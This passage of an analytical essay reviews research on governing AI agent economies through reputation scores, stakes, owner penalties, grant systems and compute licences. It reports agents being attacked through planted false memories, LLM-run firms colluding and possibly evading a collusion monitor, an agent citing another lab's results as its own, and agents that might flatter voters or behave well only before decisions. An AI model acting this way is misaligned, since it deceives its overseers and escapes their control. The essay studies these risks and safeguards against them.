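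Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a 300-by-300 grid of level and maturity. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft was worthwhile. The simple formula was accurate when reputations changed very slowly. When they changed faster, it was less accurate, and temptation could rise with reputation in one part of the grid and fall in another.

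These results come from a model with no random ratings and no rival agents, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from a real market. The 8% figure is much less certain than the finding that patience and detection matter.

### Keeping the old name

A thief sometimes loses less by keeping its old identity. Suppose an agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, and each period's feedback moves its level a tenth of the way towards the latest rating. After a theft that earns the worst possible rating, its volume falls from 90% of the maximum to about 86%. If it started again with a new identity, its volume would fall to 1%.

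Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an established agent with given future prospects, theft is at least as attractive when the agent can keep its old identity afterwards as when it must replace it. Their simulations mostly support this result. A serious, proven fraud should therefore wipe out the agent's score or close its account, not count as one bad rating among hundreds.

If new names are free, however, a platform can make an old name worthless but cannot leave its owner worse off than any other newcomer. To punish fraud more heavily, it must treat all newcomers badly, make new names costly, or require a deposit.

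### What stakes cost honest agents

A thief loses its stake once, but an honest agent pays to keep its stake tied up in every period. If tying up money costs 7.5% per period and the next period counts for 95% as much as this one, those payments are worth one and a half times the stake. A larger stake can then make stealing more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-changing version of the model, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the stake costs less than the fees it earns. Gatta and colleagues leave larger stakes for future research.

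Stakes also reduce the effort honest agents put into their work. In the example with a 36% stake, tying up the money costs the agent 0.72 per 100 of volume, which cuts its income from 5 to 4.28. New business is then worth less, so the agent has less reason to improve its ratings. The model also predicts that effort falls as an agent's level rises, because a top-rated agent has little left to gain, but that effort rises with maturity.

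Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. A platform can also lower the cost by paying interest on stakes or by accepting assets that have few other uses. A stake proportional to volume suits small newcomers better than Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, because they have to deposit only a small amount.

### Is it still the same agent?

In the cases so far, the agent behind a name stayed the same until its owner replaced the name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models lack this continuity, and that reputation therefore cannot govern them. The title refers to a condition in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, and courts have never agreed on how to assign responsibility when someone has it.

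An agent's name identifies what Hu and colleagues call a container, but the agent's behaviour depends on the parts inside. The owner can change most of those parts without telling anyone.

| What changes | What can stay the same | What the old score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, instructions, memory, owner | The new model's skills and habits |
| Instructions | Name, model, memory, owner | Behaviour under the new instructions |
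| Memory | Name, model, instructions, owner | Lost lessons or false records |
| Owner | Name, model, instructions, memory | The new owner's intentions |

These changes can be large. Hu and colleagues cite research by Deshpande and colleagues in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. They also cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeded 98% of the time.

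An agent's behaviour can drift even if none of its parts are replaced. *Dissociative Identity* reports that conversations resembling therapy made a model drift from its usual character about seven times as fast. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had failed to maintain its assigned identity. The experiments varied whether Paul received its persona instructions at every turn or only at the start of a session.

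A change of owner is a different problem, because the agent may work exactly as before until its new owner decides to cheat. But selling a name isn't always harmful. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which sellers stay honest to the end of their careers because they can sell a good name when they leave.

Speed makes these problems worse, because an agent can complete thousands of tiny jobs in a few hours, build a long record, and then cheat on one large job. Measuring an agent's maturity by how much independent customers have paid it, as Anduin does for trust, would make this trick more expensive.

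Hu and colleagues want to bind each score to the agent's exact configuration. A cryptographic proof would show which model, instructions, tools and memory the agent is using, and any change would trigger new tests and reset the score. Deciding which changes should count is difficult. An agent's memory changes after almost every job, so a strict rule would keep resetting honest agents' scores and treating them as newcomers, but a loose rule would let an owner replace a careful agent with a cheap one and keep the careful agent's score.

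Hu and colleagues overstate parts of their argument. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when names are free, but Friedman and Resnick actually showed that cooperation survives with lower payoffs, about 5% lower in the earlier example. Agents also don't have to change between jobs. Hu and colleagues concede that a reputation system called RepuNet works in simulations with stable identities and configurations, and platforms could require that stability for important work.

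### Can a penalty change an agent's conduct?

Hu and colleagues also argue that punishing an agent achieves nothing. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it works, so a bad rating doesn't change them. The owner could record the penalty in the agent's memory or instructions, and the agent might promise to do better, but the lesson is lost if somebody clears that record.

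This shows that penalties may not last, but an agent can respond to an incentive without suffering or learning permanently. In CoopEval, models cooperated more when future partners could see their record, although nobody retrained them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar point about the law: a capable agent has a reason to avoid a penalty that would stop it from achieving its goal, whether or not it is conscious.

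Scores can also change a population without changing any single agent, by shifting work away from strategies that fail. This works only if the platform can recognise a failed strategy when someone redeploys it under another name, which is a good reason to record agents' configurations.

### Penalties on owners

The simplest reply to Hu and colleagues is to attach scores and penalties to the agents' owners, who remember them and have something to lose. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes taking the owner's deposit, lowering their reputation, and permanently withdrawing their right to deploy new agents. This ban works only if the platform can recognise an owner who returns under another name.

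Hu and colleagues partly accept this reply. To critics who point out that companies have reputations but no bodies, they answer that shareholders, managers and employees suffer when a company's reputation falls. An agent's owner can suffer in the same way. Their main objection is that the link between an agent and its owner may weaken over time. Most agents today have an identifiable operator, but as agents hire other agents, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for decisions they could neither see nor control. Some agents may have no owner at all, for example because other agents started them or their owners abandoned them while they were still running.

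Some of these gaps come from poor record-keeping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that share login credentials, and agents that serve several people without recording who requested each task. An organisation can fix both by giving every agent a permanent identifier with a named owner and logging the requester of each task. Agents with no owner are harder to manage, but a platform can refuse to give them valuable work unless someone deposits money on their behalf.

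Even a reliable link between an agent and its owner doesn't compensate victims of fraud. He and colleagues point out that a victim gets nothing back when the fraudster's reputation falls, and needs to know whom to sue. A stake can help if the platform pays it to the victim.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding owners liable will not be enough, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate tying it to the A-corp and its human owners. If the A-corp caused harm, it could lose the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their own goals. This would give the managers a reason to supervise the agents under them and to share control only with AI systems that have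 the same goals.

The idea would need new laws, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. It also has the same weakness as a small stake. An A-corp with few assets has little to lose, so its managers could move the profits out, let it go bankrupt and start another. To prevent this, courts would need to be able to recover the money or hold the owners responsible.

Owners' scores also can't replace agents' scores, because an honest owner may run a bad agent and a fraudster may run a skilled one. A platform could record honesty under the owner's name and skill under the agent's configuration. If an owner replaced Careful with Cheap, the platform would test the new agent's skill from scratch but keep the owner's honesty record. Owners who wanted to stay anonymous could post a larger deposit instead.

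## Turning scores and votes into compute

A deposit works because the platform already holds the owner's money, but scores and votes affect an agent only if something it needs depends on them, such as customers, permission to act, or compute (the processing power it runs on).

### A written rule and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make, and each product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The firms couldn't talk to each other but could see past output, prices and profits. In earlier experiments, models in this position had divided the market, each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival.

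The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, with six pairings of models:

- *No rule.* The firms simply tried to maximise profit.
- *Written rule.* Each firm's prompt forbade collusion and market division.
- *Enforced rule.* A program watched the market for signs of collusion and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms that went back to competing could work off their penalties.

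| Condition | Average collusion level (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written rule | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rule | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written rule had no reliable effect. It lowered the average level from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rule lowered the average level in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs, but only 12 suspensions.

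As with stakes, a penalty has to be larger when it is less certain. Collusion doesn't pay if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion adds $500 to a firm's profit and the program penalises it half the time, the penalty must be at least $1,000.

The experiment is less conclusive about what the firms did instead. Two of the signs that triggered penalties, specialisation by firm and concentration by product, also determine the collusion level in the table, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs while still limiting output in other ways. Their average total profit fell from about $79,800 to $66,800, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for some of that drop. Under the enforced rule, firms also received a notice about their status every round, so the three-way comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the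 effect of the notices. Markets with more than two firms, or with firms that can communicate with each other, might be harder to police.

### Grants in a society of researchers

A platform can also make compute itself conditional. In Research City, the society of about ten thousand research agents that Asaria and colleagues run, a project gets compute only if it wins a grant. The applicants are a few hundred *principal investigators*, long-lived agents that each keep a record of their own work and can lead a group of about a hundred others. They belong to labs with different research aims. Compute comes from a single pool of credit, measured in dollars, and the city hands it out in four steps:

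1. A human, called the mayor, publishes a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Every principal investigator in those labs decides independently whether to write a proposal or decline. A decline is a full document that argues against doing the work, and the city keeps it.
3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is a bet worth taking.
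4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the call's budget. Unspent credit goes back to the pool.

The mayor does not tell agents what to work on. Asaria and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance which research will succeed, so a planner that assigned every task would mostly be guessing. The mayor still has a lot of influence through the wording of calls, the choice of labs, the judges' instructions and the size of the pool. A narrow call sent to a single lab would be close to an assignment, although the lab's investigators could still refuse.

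The three judges replace the stakeholders' vote in the governing loop. People affected by the research have no say unless the mayor writes their concerns into a call or a judge's instructions.

The mayor also chooses the initial mix of strategies. *Mavericks* propose risky work, *followers* extend results that already look promising, and *skeptics* try to replicate or refute others' findings. Skeptics compete for the same credit as everyone else and never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. A test of a claim can win funding whether or not the claim turns out to be true, so a lab loses no credit for a negative result.

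### What the city has produced

Labs have filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them became funded projects. No human had to act between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

On the same proposals, the method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other, but the boldness judge's average was about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Either bold proposals are rare or the judge is too harsh, and Asaria and colleagues suggest rescoring the proposals with a modified judge to find out. If the city averages the three scores, taking 12 points off every boldness score doesn't change the ranking. Harshness would matter if it varied between proposals or if proposals needed a minimum score.

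The mayor's first broad aim was to improve the training of language models, and it didn't specify a technique. The labs' work converged on "growth", which is training a small model and then enlarging it instead of training the large one from scratch. An early lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the compute used to train the small model. Another lab then proposed rebuilding the whole experiment with that compute included. It reported that growth reached the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less compute.

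That lab ran each version three times, and the gain was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences between its from-scratch runs. But it had prepared the training data again, and its from-scratch results were very different from the earlier lab's. Several other labs tested the same claim and didn't all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

It isn't known whether the institutions caused any of this, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with other ways of organising agents at equal compute. They plan to give the same calls and credit to a planner that assigns tasks and to a swarm with no institutions. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

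Agents can get around the grant system by mistake. In one incident, an agent in a funded project listed the jobs running on the city's shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. If such mistakes go unnoticed, a lab could build its reputation on work it never did.

Asaria and colleagues see the compute pool as the natural point of human control. Calls, invitations and judges' instructions are text, which agents could learn to rewrite, but agents can't create more compute by writing text. This control weakens if agents can earn money elsewhere and buy their own compute.

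*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also treats compute and other resources as something for institutions to manage. It outlines markets in which AI agents and human scientists would set research priorities together, assign credit and track who is liable.

### When early winners keep winning

Grants can make a small early lead grow. A lab that wins a grant produces results, the results improve its reputation, and the reputation helps it win the next grant. This is *cumulative advantage*, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968.

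Suppose two equally good labs compete for one grant at a time, and each lab's chance of winning is proportional to one plus its past wins. The first grant is a coin toss. The winner then has a two-thirds chance of getting the second grant and, if it wins again, a three-quarters chance of getting the third. After 100 grants, the luckier lab has won about 75 on average. If every grant were a coin toss, it would have won about 54.

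Judges could avoid this by ignoring reputation, but then they would lose information about who does good work. If the panel does see reputations, Asaria and colleagues' design adds a lottery for proposals near the funding line. Suppose a call can fund three of seven proposals, which score 88, 81, 72, 71, 70, 69 and 54. An ordinary ranking funds the 72 and rejects the 71, although a one-point difference probably means little. With a lottery band from 69 to 74, the top two still get grants, and the next four each have a 25% chance of getting the third.

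In the two-lab example, if a fair draw decided half of the grants and the record decided the rest, the luckier lab would win about 58 of 100 grants instead of 75. A wider band reduces the luckier lab's advantage further, but weaker proposals also win funding more often. Asaria and colleagues do not settle how wide the band should be or whether a well-executed negative result should improve a lab's reputation.

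*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for cumulative advantage in a simulation of academic research. Its AI researchers chose topics, wrote proposals, reviewed papers and left when their budgets ran out. Funding panels considered applicants' track records, so an early grant could lead to more. Jin and colleagues compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Over the next three years, the winners received 1.5 units less funding than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 less to 11.5 more. Jin and colleagues therefore found no advantage but couldn't rule out a modest one.

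Funding still became unequal. In three larger simulations, each with 5,000 researchers, the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, close to 1 if one person has everything) rose from about 0.04 to 0.36 in ten years. About half of the researchers had dropped out by then.

Luck may explain much of this inequality. If everybody had a 20% chance of a grant each year, independent of their record, the number of grants per person would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.35 after ten years. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but chance can produce unequal funding, so a platform can't infer cumulative advantage from inequality alone. To test for cumulative advantage, it has to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, as Jin and colleagues did, or run some calls with a lottery and some without.

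Selection can remove a strategy even without cumulative advantage. By year ten, 41% of the researchers who moved into distant topics were still active, compared with about 53% of those who stayed closer to their earlier work. Those who moved far were also less likely to write a highly cited paper, so keeping more of them would not necessarily be an improvement. "Cautious explorers", who often changed topic but stayed near what they knew, were the most likely to write one.

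Funding calls can also attract too many applications, because an agent can write one with almost no effort. One small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting them per lab, or sorting them quickly before full review. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, researchers could submit two papers per project instead of one, while the number of grants stayed fixed. Accepted papers rose by 63%, but the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%, a decline that a platform measuring only output would have missed.

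### Paying to start or stop an agent

In Research City, one person controls the budget. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a mathematical model in which the people affected by an agent decide how much compute it gets. They contribute from a special currency that only humans hold, either to let the agent run or to stop it. Each side's contributions count as

(√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

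The formula comes from *quadratic funding*, a method for dividing money among public projects that favours those with many backers. Suppose five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36. The supporters count for (5 × √4)² = 100, and the objector counts for (√36)² = 36. The supporters win by 64, although they gave only 20 in total.

The agent starts if support exceeds objection by a *start margin*. It then keeps running while the difference stays above a lower *halt margin*. Using two margins stops the agent from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Support alone must also reach a fixed minimum. The table assumes a start margin of 50, a halt margin of 20, five supporters who always give 4 each, and one objector.

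| Period | Support | Objection | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36 | 64 | The agent starts |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | 36 | It keeps running |
| 3 | 100 | 81 | 19 | It stops |
| 4 | 100 | 64 | 36 | It stays off |

The difference also determines how much compute the agent gets, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set in advance. If each point were worth one hour of compute and the ceiling were 50 hours, the agent would get 50 hours in the first period and 36 in the second. More support can't raise the ceiling, and an agent that fails its safety requirements gets nothing, however popular it is.

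To enforce the decision, the platform would issue a signed digital licence that names the model, its compute budget and an expiry date. The chip running the agent would stop it when the budget ran out or the licence expired. Such hardware exists as prototypes. Whoever holds the signing key ultimately controls the agents' compute, so Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among stakeholders' representatives or giving it to a regulator.

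### Nine names, and other ways to win

The formula gives more weight to the same total when it comes from more contributors, so it also rewards false identities. If the objector splits the 36 over nine names with 4 each, the objection counts for (9 × √4)² = 324 instead of 36 and outweighs the supporters' 100. In general, dividing a contribution equally among k names multiplies its effect by k.

Chandra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every contributor is a verified, distinct human. But a verified objector could still keep 4 and give eight friends 4 each to contribute. The researchers leave protection against such collusion to other systems.

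Nobody has to cheat for the formula to give a troubling result. Suppose the platform in the running example used it for Fast, and everyone contributed as much as the outcome was worth to them. The 40 users would give 1 each, the 35 operators 0.5 and the 25 third parties 4:

support = (40 × √1 + 35 × √0.5)² ≈ 4,192

objection = (25 × √4)² = 2,500

Fast would run by a wide margin, although it does 100 of harm and only 57.5 of good. Adding up the contributions directly would stop it. The square roots reduce the influence of wealth, but also that of people who suffer unusually serious harm.

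A bond is supposed to help these people. The company that runs the agent deposits money, and if the agent causes verified harm, the people it harmed receive the bond. But only those who contributed to the objection qualify, so a third party who had never heard of the vote would get nothing.

### What the theorems assume

Chandra and colleagues' main theorem predicts that the agent will start exactly when support, counted at the most each person is willing to give, is large enough and exceeds objection by the start margin. Besides honest identities, it relies on three strong assumptions:

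- Everyone knows how much the agent helps or harms everyone else.
- People contribute up to the value of the outcome to them and no more. Chandra and colleagues take this from earlier models of crowdfunding.
- People settle on an outcome that no group could improve for itself by acting together.

They also prove that people gain nothing by contributing to the wrong side. For supporters, this holds only if their contribution plus the bonus for a failed campaign is no larger than their benefit from the agent. Otherwise supporters might prefer the campaign to fail.

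Part of the main proof seems to conflict with the payment rules. The proof assumes that objectors who lose the vote are no worse off for having contributed, but if the agent runs, the platform spends all the contributions, including theirs. If objectors do lose their money, those who expect to lose the vote have a reason not to contribute, and the vote would understate the objection.

Chandra and colleagues limit the model to agents with a clear group of affected people, reversible effects and results that someone can check. Agents that allocate power on a city grid or schedule work in a shared laboratory fit well. They exclude general chatbots, because no clear group could vote on them, and personal assistants, because only one person is in charge. They also exclude trading agents that compete against others, and anything that can do irreversible harm, such as weapons.

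Chandra and colleagues think the deepest problem is that an agent may influence its own electorate. It could flatter the people who vote on it, create the appearance of a popular movement, or behave especially well before each decision. Earlier research on public projects offers no solution, because a bridge or a park can't campaign for its own funding. Chandra and colleagues suggest deciding claims for damages on verified outcomes instead of opinion, and separating the agent's operation from its governance, but they acknowledge that these measures don't solve the problem. Their work is theoretical, with no simulation or trial.

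### Reputation that earns work but not votes

The proposed system *AgentCity* is designed to prevent successful agents from taking over the rules. The rules determine how the platform calculates reputation, which affects how much work an agent gets and what it earns. But neither reputation nor money gives an agent more votes.

Humans set the reputation formula, the weights for judging bids and the minimum deposits. Agents vote on what work to do and on its budgets and deadlines. Each agent has one vote, and Copeland's method combines their rankings.

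Agents then bid for the work. With the default weights, a bid scores

0.6 × reputation × match with the task + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose Careful and Cheap bid for a job with a budget of 100, and both match it perfectly.

| Agent | Reputation | Price | Quality part | Price part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Cheap | 0.6 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

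Cheap wins narrowly, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Careful would win by 0.69 to 0.63, so whoever sets the weights can decide which strategy gets the work.

An agent's reputation also changes its pay, from 25% below the normal rate for the worst score to 25% above it for the best. The bonuses come from a shared treasury, which under the default settings would pay out $98,700 a month and take in only $51,000. To limit cumulative advantage, the design also stops any single agent from winning more than about 63% of the tasks when there are at least 15 agents. This limit is generous, since an equal share among 15 agents would be less than 7%.

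An owner can get around the one-way flow by spending an agent's earnings on deposits for more agents to gain votes. AgentCity links every agent to a human owner, so it could give each owner a single vote instead.

The main experiment would test 23 predictions with 200 agents, including whether enforced contracts work better than instructions in a prompt. When the design appeared, the experiment was in progress and only pilot studies with five agents had finished. For now, the best evidence comparing contracts with prompts is the market simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which tested a different system.

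### Authority that depends on the score

An agent's permissions can also depend on its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority* in their framework for delegating work to agents. Agents with low reputations could make only small transactions and would work under supervision, while those with high reputations would need little oversight.

An agent's permissions would also depend on the stakes of the task. An agent with a reputation above some threshold could have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. In a hospital or a power station, even a top-rated agent would receive permission for one task at a time, and a person might have to approve each task. An agent that hired another could pass on only the permissions needed for the delegated work.

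If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the platform would immediately cancel its permissions and any it had passed on to other agents. This could stop a compromised agent before it did much damage, but it would also give attackers a new use for false ratings. When a bad rating costs less than a cent, a competitor could shut down an honest agent in the middle of a job, which would also stop the agents working for it.

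Light supervision of the best-rated agents carries the opposite risk. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent with an excellent reputation can have the most to gain from a single theft, and under graduated authority it would also be the least closely watched. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the proposal. A platform that tried it could still check its top-rated agents at random, and shut an agent down automatically over a falling score only if the bad ratings came from customers with proof of payment.
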